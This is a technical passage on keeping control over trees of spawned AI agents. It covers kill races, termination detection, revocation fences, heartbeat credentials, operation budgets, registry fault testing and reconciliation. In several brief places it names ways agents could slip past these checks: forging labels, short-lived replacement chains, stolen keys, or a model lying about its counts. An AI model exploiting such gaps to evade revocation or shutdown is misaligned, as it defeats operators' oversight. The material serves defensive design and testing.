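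`fork` itself provides part of the protection. Before completing a fork, the kernel checks whether the parent has a signal waiting. If a kill signal has arrived, the fork fails and the parent dies without creating a new child. This check does not stop a child that the parent created a moment earlier.

Control groups, or *cgroups*, close that gap. A cgroup is a set of processes that the kernel tracks together, and a new process normally joins its parent's group. Writing `1` to the group's `cgroup.kill` file kills every process in the group and its subgroups. According to the kernel's documentation, this handles processes that fork or move between groups during the kill.

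In the first version of `cgroup.kill`, the kernel set a flag, killed the processes in the group, and cleared the flag. Any fork that found the flag set would kill its own child. In 2025, kernel developers fixed a race in which a whole kill could begin and end between a fork's last check for signals and the moment the child joined the group. The flag was clear again by then, so the child survived. The kernel now uses an epoch instead, a counter that it raises at each kill. It reads the counter at the start and end of each fork and kills the child if the value has changed.

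An operator who runs each job's agents in their own cgroup can therefore kill all of a job's processes on one machine without a race, even if the run registry has missed some. But this works only because the kernel creates every process on the machine and keeps the list of them. Killing an agent doesn't withdraw a request it has already sent to another machine to start a child.

### A start request in flight between machines

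Suppose agent R has started agent A on another machine. A sends a request to a third machine to start agent C, then finishes its work. The request takes 50 milliseconds to arrive. If a stopper polls the machines during that time, it correctly finds that R is idle, A has finished and C does not exist, but C still starts when the request arrives.

In 1980, Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published an algorithm that detects this situation. It applies to any computation that begins at one process and spreads by messages. Each process counts the messages it has sent that the recipients haven't yet acknowledged. When a message activates an idle process, the sender becomes that process's parent in the algorithm's tree. The process acknowledges later messages immediately, but it doesn't acknowledge the message that activated it until it is idle and its own count has reached zero.

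| Moment | A's count | R's count |
|---|---|---|
| A's request to start C is in flight | 1 | 1 |
| C is running | 1 | 1 |
| C finishes and acknowledges A's request | 0 | 1 |
| A acknowledges R's request | 0 | 0 |

R's count stays at 1 while the request is in transit, even though every machine looks idle. Once R is idle and its count reaches zero, nothing is running and no message is in transit.

This counting works well with a raised epoch. When the third machine receives the request under the old epoch, it refuses to start C and acknowledges the request immediately. A can then acknowledge R, and the counts fall to zero without C ever running. The software that starts agents should keep the counts, since a model might miscount or follow an instruction to lie about them.

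The algorithm assumes that messages arrive and machines don't crash. If a request is lost or A's machine loses power, R's count never reaches zero. This failure is safe in that R won't report a running tree as finished, but the stopper may wait forever for a tree that has already ended.

### Work that outlives every process

Termination detection also doesn't quite establish what an operator needs to know, which is whether the job can still lead to further action. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that even when every process is idle, a scheduled job, a stored credential or a half-completed transaction can still do so. Conversely, a shared worker may be busy with another job that the operator doesn't want to stop.

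In one example, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The operator cancels the task, gets a success reply, revokes the agent's token, and sees the agent's process exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still turn the reservation into a purchase. MCP and A2A, two common agent protocols, treat cancellation as a request, and a successful reply doesn't mean the underlying work has stopped.

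Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that stops all work done under one grant of authority, which they call a *root*. It begins with a *root cut*, a single durable write in which a central ledger retires the root's current epoch and freezes two lists. One list contains the services that the root's work can reach, and the other contains the messages still in flight between them. After the cut, nobody can use the retired epoch to create or delegate permissions. But agents and queued jobs that already have permission can still act, because the cut doesn't reach the providers.

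Each provider therefore installs its own *fence* and from then on rejects any action under the retired epoch. It also issues a receipt for each action it accepted before the fence that was still open at the cut or came after the cut. Machines don't need to compare clocks, since each provider only has to identify which actions came before its own fence.

After the cut, agents can keep acting until the slowest fence is in place. If a payment provider in the invented example installed its fence 0.2 seconds after the cut, the 4,455 agents could still make about 890 calls to it. The protocol would account for each accepted action but would not reverse it. If the fence took a minute, every agent would finish before it was installed. A gate such as SoundGate, which refuses actions from cancelled runs, could serve as a fence for the tools behind it.

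The protocol also tracks messages in flight individually. Each has a unique identifier, and the protocol matches every send with exactly one final result, which can be acceptance, rejection by a fence, or expiry. This is stricter than comparing totals, where one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

A shared worker can continue after one root is retired if it has sufficient permission from another root, but it must explicitly switch to that permission. If a task needs permission from both roots, retiring either root ends the task.

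The protocol can reach three verdicts:

- *Quiescent* means that the evidence is complete. Every fence is in place, the protocol has accounted for every action and message under the retired epoch, and none of that authority can produce a new action.
- *Not quiescent* means that there is evidence of something still open, such as a running task or an unacknowledged message.
- *Indeterminate* means that evidence is missing or contradictory, for instance because a provider can't be reached or has no way to install a fence.

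A timeout never turns the second or third verdict into the first. The three verdicts let a company that has to confirm a shutdown to a government distinguish between knowing that something is still running and being unable to tell. A plain success or failure code would combine those two cases.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with 17 cases on a local machine, and all 17 came out as they expected. In the most informative ones, a worker process scheduled an action, received a cancellation, acknowledged it, and then attempted the action anyway:

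| What the stopper did | Cases | Result of the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted |
| Cut the root and cancelled, with no fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cut the root, installed a fence and cancelled | 2 | Rejected |

The fence also held after a restart and when a second process tried to act on data from before the cut. A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 deliberately altered records.

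The suite contacted no real providers, and its service names stood for types of service. It supports the protocol's logic, especially the claim that an epoch change without fences still allows late actions, but it doesn't show how long the protocol would take across a dozen companies' systems. Many providers would first have to build the fences.

The proofs also assume that somebody has registered every path by which the retired authority could act. If a listed service can't supply evidence, the protocol correctly returns an indeterminate verdict. But it doesn't check services missing from the list, so it can declare the root quiescent while an agent keeps using a password for one of them. Zhu and Wang exclude this case from their guarantee and leave it to audits of the list.

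### Leases and heartbeat credentials

A stop order can't reach an unlisted agent, but the agent's credential can still expire. If every credential lasts only a few seconds unless the control plane renews it, and the control plane refuses renewals under the old epoch, unlisted agents lose access without anyone having to find them. Suppose a crash during the burst leaves 222 agents without records. With a 10-second lease, they can make at most 2,220 calls after the stop order, compared with up to 13,320 if they run undetected for their full minute.

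The service that receives the calls has to check the lease, though, and a permanent password has no lease to check.

Ordinary leases also require the agent to contact whoever renews them. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, ties a child's credential to signs of life from its parent instead:

1. The parent signs a short message, the heartbeat, at a fixed interval and sends it to its children.
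2. A child that wants to use a service attaches the latest heartbeat to its request and signs the two together.
3. The service checks both signatures, checks that the heartbeat comes from that child's parent, and uses its own clock to check the heartbeat's age.
4. If the heartbeat is too old, the service refuses the request.

The service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so the check works even if the network to the registry is down. To revoke the children, the operator stops the parent. The longest time for which a child can still get access is

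maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error.

At the recommended settings, this is 30 + 10 = 40 seconds, not counting clock error. The extra 10 seconds come from counting age in whole intervals. If the parent stops just after signing a heartbeat, a service that accepts heartbeats up to three intervals old will keep accepting that one until a fourth interval has passed.

In the invented example, 40 seconds is most of an agent's lifetime. If the heartbeats stopped at second 10, all 11,110 agents could keep working for 40 more seconds and make 444,400 calls. The mechanism is therefore a reasonable backstop for a few unlisted agents but a poor way to stop a whole tree. An interval of 2 seconds and a maximum age of 6 seconds would cut the limit to 8 seconds but would require five times as many heartbeats.

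Deochake also tested the scheme with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Five workers kept calling tools after their orchestrator had stopped. With ordinary access tokens that last an hour, they made 175 more calls in 45 seconds and could have continued. When they used heartbeat credentials instead, their calls stopped after 12 seconds, within the 20-second limit, and totaled 48. In a hierarchy of 49 agents, stopping the root cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds, also under the 20-second limit. One smaller test with three levels took 8.16 seconds, slightly over its 8-second limit.

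The paper's algorithm, as written, checks only one parent's heartbeat. In a deep tree, that would let a surviving coordinator keep its own workers alive after the root had stopped. Elsewhere in the paper, Deochake says that the number of signatures to check grows with the depth of the hierarchy, which implies a heartbeat from every ancestor. An operator who adopts the scheme should make sure that services check the whole chain, especially because an unlisted parent may be the one still sending heartbeats.

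Heartbeat credentials fail closed, so if a network fault stops heartbeats from arriving for 40 seconds, services refuse legitimate agents too. Occasional losses do little harm; in a simulation with 10% of heartbeats lost, services wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts. The scheme also depends on keeping the parent's signing key secret, since anyone who stole it could keep producing valid heartbeats. Deochake suggests holding the key in secure hardware.

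### How much an agent can do after revocation

Parakhin compares four ways to limit how many actions an agent takes after an operator revokes its permission. The operator can send the revocation to the agent immediately, have the agent check at intervals whether its permission still holds, wait for a lease to expire, or give each permission a fixed budget of operations.

| Method | Most actions after revocation | Parakhin's simulation | One agent in the invented example |
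|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate revocation | Action rate × network delay | 500 | Under 1, with a 50 ms delay |
| Lease | Action rate × lease length | 6,000 | 10, with a 10-second lease |
| Operation budget | The budget | 50 | 50, with a budget of 50 |

These results come from simulations of a single agent that made exactly 100 calls per time step, with a network delay of 5 steps, a lease of 60 and a budget of 50. Because the simulations had no randomness, they could only reproduce the formulas, which they did exactly. The results illustrate the formulas well but are not measurements of a real system.

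For the slow agents in the last column, the lease is a tighter limit than the budget. Immediate revocation looks best there, but the formula assumes that the message arrives and that the sender knows where to send it. Only the other three methods limit an unlisted agent.

### Budgets that multiply

An operation budget limits one agent's use of one permission. Parakhin notes that the limit doesn't apply to a chain of agents with separate budgets. If each agent in the invented tree gets its own 50 operations when it starts, the whole tree can perform

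11,111 × 50 = 555,550

operations, including the root's. Without limits on depth and number, the total has no ceiling. An agent that spent its whole budget on spawning could create 50 children with 2,500 operations between them. If those went on spawning too, the next generation would have 125,000. Parakhin's simulations used between one and ten agents and didn't test agents that create others with new budgets.

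One remedy is to take each child's budget out of its parent's. A parent with 50 operations that gives 5 to each of nine children keeps 5 for itself. The total stays at 50 however deep the tree goes, so agents can't get around the limit by spawning. However, the root must start with enough for the whole tree. For the invented tree, that would be 666,660 calls, and a revocation early in the run would leave most of them unused.

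The operator can tighten the limit by giving out small budgets, topping them up, and checking the epoch at each top-up and each spawn. Suppose every agent gets 5 operations at a time and the stopper raises the epoch at second 4. The 4,455 agents with records can then perform at most 22,275 more operations, because none can get a refill or create a child with a new budget. This requires a check every five operations, or about 2,222 checks a second when the full tree is running.

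### Child agents in the Agent Identity Protocol draft

A proposed standard already includes some limits on what a parent can pass on. Singla (2026), in *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, describes a system for identifying agents, delegating permissions to them and revoking those permissions. The version from May 2026 forbids giving a child any capability that its parent lacks, and it has a field that sets the maximum depth of delegation. Singla published a newer version in June, which expires on 12 December 2026. It is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an adopted standard, and an implementer should check its delegation rules against the earlier ones. (Cao and Arango Gutierrez (2026), in *Agent Identity Protocol*, have proposed something else under the same name.)

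The capability rule limits each child to actions its parent could take, but a thousand children can each take the same action. A depth limit doesn't cap the number of children at each level, so an operator still needs a limit on the total number of agents or a budget that they share.

The May version also sets how quickly a revocation takes effect. For low-risk operations, services can rely on a published list of revoked agents that the registry must update within 15 minutes. The invented tree runs for only 70 seconds, so it could finish before its revocation appeared on the list. Sensitive operations require a live check with the registry at every interaction. That would stop the agents in time, but if all of their calls were sensitive, the registry would have to answer 11,110 checks a second.

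## Testing the registry and finding agents it missed

An operator can choose a sound design and still lose track of agents because of a bug, a wrong setting or an unexpected fault. "Our registry is strongly consistent" is too vague for an auditor to check. A useful claim describes something that a test could show to be false:

1. No agent receives its task before its record commits.
2. No agent produces a first effect before its record commits.
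3. A committed record survives the loss of any one replica.
4. After a stop order reports success, no agent from the old epoch is running or can start.
5. 99.9% of agents appear in the stopper's list within two seconds of starting.

Synchronous registration with an up-to-date list and epochs should satisfy all five claims. Asynchronous registration violates claim 1 by design, and it satisfies claim 2 only if a gateway holds each agent's actions until its record commits.

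One counterexample refutes any of claims 1 to 4. Claim 5 allows exceptions, so it could still be true if 11 agents in the invented tree ran without ever being listed. The operator should therefore add a limit for the slowest cases, such as "no agent runs unlisted for more than 30 seconds".

A tool that follows the registry's stream of changes can't guarantee such a limit on its own. According to etcd's *API guarantees*, changes normally arrive within about 10 milliseconds, but there is no maximum delay, and in an unhealthy cluster they might never arrive.

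Claim 2 is hard to test by comparing timestamps, because the registry and the service that receives the effect use different clocks. A test can avoid this problem by delaying the registry write for five seconds and giving the agent a harmless tool that counts its calls. Any call that arrives before the test releases the write refutes the claim. The agent can be a small program that always requests the same tools, which is cheaper than using a real model and makes the test repeatable.

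### Six fault tests

| Test | Expected with synchronous registration | Expected with asynchronous registration | Symptom of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash the spawner between its two steps | A record without an agent | An agent without a record, until a later check finds it | Synchronous: a running agent has no record. Asynchronous: the later check misses it |
| Cut off one replica | Starts continue through the majority, and control planes on the other side follow their outage rule | Agents start on both sides, and the missing records arrive after the repair | The isolated replica returns an old list without a warning, or records never arrive |
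| Pause the registry's leader | Starts stall until the followers elect a new leader | Agents keep starting, and the number unlisted rises and then falls | The old leader wakes up and returns an outdated list, or a committed record disappears |
| Fill the queue | New starts wait or fail with a clear error | Agents keep starting, and the sender saves or counts every record that the queue rejects | Synchronous: an agent starts after the queue rejects its record. Asynchronous: records disappear without being counted |
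| Run a spawn burst | Starts slow down to the rate at which the registry can commit records | The number unlisted peaks and returns to zero | The final number of records is lower than the number of starts |
| Issue a stop order during the burst | The registry refuses every new record with the old epoch | Spawners refuse new starts once the new epoch reaches them, and late records mark agents for stopping | An agent from the old epoch is running after the stop reports success |

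Killing the spawner at random is an inefficient way to hit the gap between its two steps. If the spawner starts one agent a second and each write takes 10 milliseconds, about 1 kill in 100 happens during a write. Engineers can instead add *failpoints*, places in the code where a test can halt the program, as etcd's developers do.

Random kills are more useful during a burst, when about 11 writes are in progress at any moment. Heavy load can also expose bugs that don't appear in a quiet system. Siarkowicz (2022), in *Etcd v3.5.[0-2] is not recommended for production*, warned that killing etcd under high load occasionally left committed transactions missing from some replicas. According to etcd's list of past bugs, the project's own tests don't generate enough load to reproduce this bug.

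When testing a partition, the engineer should send some of the stopper's reads to the isolated replica and keep watching after the connection returns. In one etcd bug, a replica that reconnected after a partition resent old changes. In a recorded test, a client received change 799 and then change 3. A dashboard with this fault could show agents as running long after they had ended.

A paused leader can cause more trouble than a crashed one because it resumes with its old data. The test should pause the leader for longer than an election takes, commit some records through the new leader, then resume the old leader and immediately request the list from it. etcd's developers list a bug in which a pause causes stale reads, affecting versions from 3.4.20 and 3.5.0 onwards. The bug became known in July 2025.

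Suppose the test fills the queue by limiting the registry to 500 writes a second and the queue to 1,000 records, then launching the invented tree. At second 10, the registry has committed 5,000 records and 1,000 are waiting, so the queue has rejected 5,110, and the counter for rejected records should match. Under synchronous registration, none of the agents with rejected records should be running unless a retry succeeded. Under asynchronous registration, they are all running, and the engineer has to show where their records went.

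The burst test should run first without other faults, so that the cause of a later failure is clear. Afterwards, the spawners' start logs and the registry's records should both show 11,110 agents.

A test of the stop order can hold one start request in the network until the stop has reported success, then deliver it. The receiving machine should refuse to start the agent. This test is especially important for an operator who stops a tree by deleting the root's record and relying on Kubernetes to remove its descendants. Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* warns that the cleanup program's cache may lack objects created while their owner is being deleted. The owner's record can then disappear while a new child still exists, so a missing record doesn't prove that the tree has stopped.

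### How Jepsen tested etcd

Jepsen, a project that tests whether databases keep their consistency guarantees, examined etcd 3.4.3, the latest version in October 2019. The same method can test a run registry. Several clients send random reads and writes at the same time while the test causes faults. The test logs when each request began, when the reply arrived and what it contained. A program called a *checker* then looks for results that those guarantees rule out.

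Suppose a client starts writing agent 23's record at 0 milliseconds and receives confirmation at 10. Another client requests the list of agents at 12 milliseconds and receives one without agent 23, although nobody has deleted the record. A linearizable registry can't return this list, because the read began after the write had finished. If the read had begun at 8 milliseconds, a list with or without agent 23 would have been valid, because the two operations would have overlapped. The checker would also have to accept either list if the write had timed out, because a write without a reply may or may not have taken effect.

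Jepsen used clusters of five machines. It crashed and paused machines, sometimes targeting the leader, shifted clocks by up to hundreds of seconds, and added and removed members. It also created network partitions, including some in which two groups of machines could not reach each other but could both reach the same machine.

In one test, clients added numbers to a shared set while other clients kept reading it, and a checker counted the times a number that should have been present was missing. The set closely resembles a registry of agents, so an engineer could run the same test with agent identifiers instead of numbers.

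In these tests, etcd's ordinary reads, writes and transactions behaved correctly under every fault. Reads returned old data only when a client chose an option that allows it. Jepsen's 2014 test of etcd 0.4.1 had found that reads could return old data by default, because a leader answered from its own copy without checking whether another leader had replaced it.

Jepsen found that two clients could hold the same etcd lock at once, even in a healthy cluster. Each lock depends on a lease, so if the client holding it pauses for too long, the lease expires and another client can take the lock. The first client may then resume and continue as if it still held the lock. With two-second leases, five clients and a pause every five seconds, about 18% of confirmed updates to a shared set were lost. A bug made the problem worse, but Jepsen concluded that no fix could eliminate the problem entirely.

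An operator might use such a lock to ensure that only one supervisor starts children under a spawn permit. But if that supervisor pauses and another takes over, the first could resume and start more children. Jepsen recommends a *fencing token*, a number that rises each time a client gets the lock. Whatever the lock protects must reject requests with an older number, much as a registry rejects an old epoch.

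The good result for ordinary operations doesn't fully cover a run registry, because Jepsen did not rigorously test deletions and did not test range queries, which return many records at once. A run registry deletes a record whenever an agent ends, and a stopper typically gets the list of agents with a range query, so an engineer should test both.

### Checking that the tests can fail

A test that always passes may be unable to detect the bug it was written to catch. To check for this, etcd's maintainers included older versions with known bugs in a later round of tests, which found all of those bugs, according to CNCF's *Autonomous testing of etcd's robustness* (2025). The engineer of a run registry can do the same by building a version that starts agents before their records commit. The test for claim 1 is broken if it passes on that version.

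The etcd tests ran inside a simulator that controls the network, the clocks and the order in which programs run, so it can replay any failure exactly. In 830 hours, it simulated four and a half years of use and found a bug present in every stable release: a client that asked for changes starting from a future version could receive old ones. The simulator also revealed a mistake in the checker's model of etcd, so a reported failure can come from an error in the test.

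The choice of faults to test matters as much as how long the tests run. Of the 17 bugs on etcd's list, seven were found only after the tests began to cover another fault or operation, such as partitions or the removal of old data. Users found six others.

### Comparing the registry with what is running

Fault tests use failures that someone thought of. To find agents that other failures left unlisted, an operator can compare the registry with independent evidence of what is running, which engineers call *reconciliation*. Each source has gaps:

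- A machine's process list shows programs but can't distinguish fifty agents that run as loops inside one of them.
- A cloud provider's inventory shows virtual machines, including forgotten ones, but not the agents inside.
- Model-call logs show every agent that uses the operator's model account, but not one that uses a stolen key or a model elsewhere.

Model-call logs are probably the best place to start looking for missed agents, because an agent can't choose its next action without a model. The gateway has to add an agent identifier to each call, since an agent could invent its own. The registry also has to keep records for a while after agents end, or a registered agent that has just finished would look like one that was never registered.

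Comparing the registry with a cloud provider's inventory can reveal machines whose records were deleted too early. Karpenter, a program that adds and removes machines for Kubernetes, attaches a marker called a *finalizer* to each machine's record, which prevents deletion until cleanup is complete. Without the finalizer, someone can delete the record and leave the virtual machine running in EC2, where it would still appear in the inventory.

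The result depends on whether the operator reads the registry or lists the running agents first. If the operator reads the registry during the invented burst and lists the agents a second later, about 1,111 new agents will seem to have no record, even though registration is working. With synchronous registration, the operator can avoid this by listing the agents first and then doing a linearizable read of the registry. Every agent on the list should already have a record, so a missing record is a real fault.

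### Consul's anti-entropy process

Consul, a product from HashiCorp, keeps a central catalogue of the services on a company's machines. A local program on each machine reports changes as they happen. It also sends its full list at intervals, in case a report went missing, a process that HashiCorp calls *anti-entropy*. HashiCorp's *Consistency* gives these approximate intervals:

| Machines | Time between full comparisons |
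|---|---|
| 1–128 | 1 minute |
| 129–256 | 2 minutes |
| 257–512 | 3 minutes |
| 513–1,024 | 4 minutes |

Each machine starts at a random point in the interval so they don't all send their lists at the same time. If a comparison fails, for example because of a full disk or a network fault, the local program logs the error and tries again at the next interval.

When the lists disagree, Consul uses the local one, so it can rebuild the whole catalogue after losing all the catalogue's data. An older page, HashiCorp's *Anti-Entropy Enforcement*, explains that Consul also deletes catalogue entries that are missing from the local list. In a run registry, this rule could delete the records of running agents if the local program restarted with an empty list. The local program should therefore scan its machine for running agents before its first comparison.

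Consul's intervals suit long-running services better than the agents in the example. With a four-minute interval, an unlisted agent that runs for 60 seconds has only a 25% chance of being alive at the next comparison.

### Whether to adopt or end an unmatched agent

When reconciliation finds an agent without a record, the operator can either end it or *adopt* it by writing a record, so that the next stop order includes it. Adoption makes sense if the agent's credential came from the control plane, its parent is in the registry under the current epoch, and its tree is within its limits. Otherwise, ending the agent is safer. The program that compares the lists can first close the agent's connection to the gateway. This prevents further effects through the gateway, preserves the evidence, and gives someone time to check for a half-finished payment.

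Kubernetes makes this decision automatically for pods. A ReplicaSet, a controller that keeps a fixed number of identical pods running, adopts any pod with the right label and no owner. In an example from Kubernetes, a user creates two such pods by hand when the ReplicaSet already has enough. The ReplicaSet adopts both and immediately terminates them as surplus.

Labels alone would be poor evidence for adopting AI agents. An agent that could choose its own label could join a trusted tree, and a typo in a label could cause a legitimate agent to be terminated.

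### Agents that live between two snapshots

A process list is a snapshot, so it misses any agent that starts and ends between two snapshots. If an agent runs for L seconds and the operator takes a snapshot every T seconds, the chance of catching it is L/T when L is less than T. A snapshot every five minutes catches 20% of 60-second agents, and a snapshot every minute catches fewer than 2% of one-second agents.

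osquery, a tool that lets administrators query an operating system as if it were a database, has the same problem with short processes. Its developers' solution is to record events as they happen and store them until someone asks. Model-call logs work similarly, so they can reveal a short-lived agent that no snapshot caught. By then the agent has ended, but the operator can still look for its children and find out why it had no record.

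Two independent sources can also give a rough estimate of how many agents both missed. Suppose process events reveal 40 unregistered agents and model-call logs reveal 50, with 20 on both lists. The process events caught 20 of the 50 agents in the logs, or 40%. If they caught 40% of all unregistered agents, there were 40 / 0.4 = 100. The two sources together found 70, so both missed about 30. If the sources tend to miss the same agents, as they often do, the true number is higher.

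### The grace period

With asynchronous registration, a new agent may have no record because the record is late, so the operator needs a grace period before acting. pkg.go.dev's *garbagecollection* (2025) describes a program that deletes groups of cloud machines whose record is gone, but only once a group is more than 30 seconds old.

A grace period lets agents run unrecorded. If the operator ignores agents younger than 30 seconds and compares the lists every 10 seconds, an unlisted agent can run for up to 40 seconds and make about 40 tool calls before the comparison catches it. An agent that always ends within 30 seconds is never caught, and if each agent starts a replacement before it ends, the chain can continue indefinitely. The operator can catch such a chain by measuring age from the start of its first agent, or from when the agents' shared credential first appeared.

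The measured delays can guide the length of the grace period. If 99.9% of records appear within 2 seconds, 30 seconds is probably much longer than necessary. With a 2-second grace period, about 11 agents in the invented tree would still look suspicious because their records were late, so the first response should be to hold these agents' actions rather than end the agents.

### No failures in 30,000 trials

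The 3/n limit for lost records applies to any test with no failures in n independent trials. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p ≈ 3/n. With no failures in 30,000 trials, the failure rate is therefore below about 0.01% at 95% confidence. At that limit, an average of one agent per run of the invented tree could still be unlisted. To show a rate below one in a million, the engineer needs 3 million starts without a failure. That takes 270 runs of the tree, or a little over five hours at 70 seconds each.

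If 30,000 agents start during a test with three crashes, the test contains only three independent trials of crash recovery. Even if all three recoveries succeed, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 63% per crash. After 100 recoveries with no failures, the highest plausible rate falls to about 3%, and it takes 299 to get below 1%.

A claim such as "99.9% within two seconds" allows 0.1% of agents to be late, but a test must find a lower rate than that to support the claim. If the true rate were 0.1%, about 30 of 30,000 agents would be late. A count of 25 is below that limit, but chance could easily explain the difference. The test supports the claim with 95% confidence only if no more than 20 agents are late.

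The result also applies only to the versions, load and faults tested. Jepsen paused etcd 3.4.3 and saw no stale reads, but later versions introduced a bug that causes stale reads after a pause. Engineers should repeat the tests after every upgrade and whenever the largest burst grows.

### Evidence for an auditor

Published measurements of agent catalogues can help an auditor judge a test's method, but they may not measure the same delay. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes tests, planned for April and May 2026, of how quickly a revocation reaches copies of a catalogue while many entries are changing. These tests would show how long people can keep choosing a withdrawn agent, but not how long a new run stays unlisted. The paper's own evaluation covers only search, with 24 queries and eight agents.

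For a run registry, an auditor should ask for:

| Evidence | What to check |
|---|---|
| Written claims | Each one gives the start rate, the faults and the software version it covers |
| Complete logs of the fault tests | They include failed runs, and someone else can run the checker on them |
| A test of a deliberately broken version | The test fails |
| The number of trials | Crashes, partitions and pauses have their own counts, separate from agents |
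| Recent reconciliation results | They show how long each unmatched agent ran, and who decided to adopt or end it |
| The grace period, comparison interval and shortest agent lifetime | Short-lived agents and chains of replacements can't escape every check |
| A live stop order during a burst | A delayed start request fails after the stop reports success |
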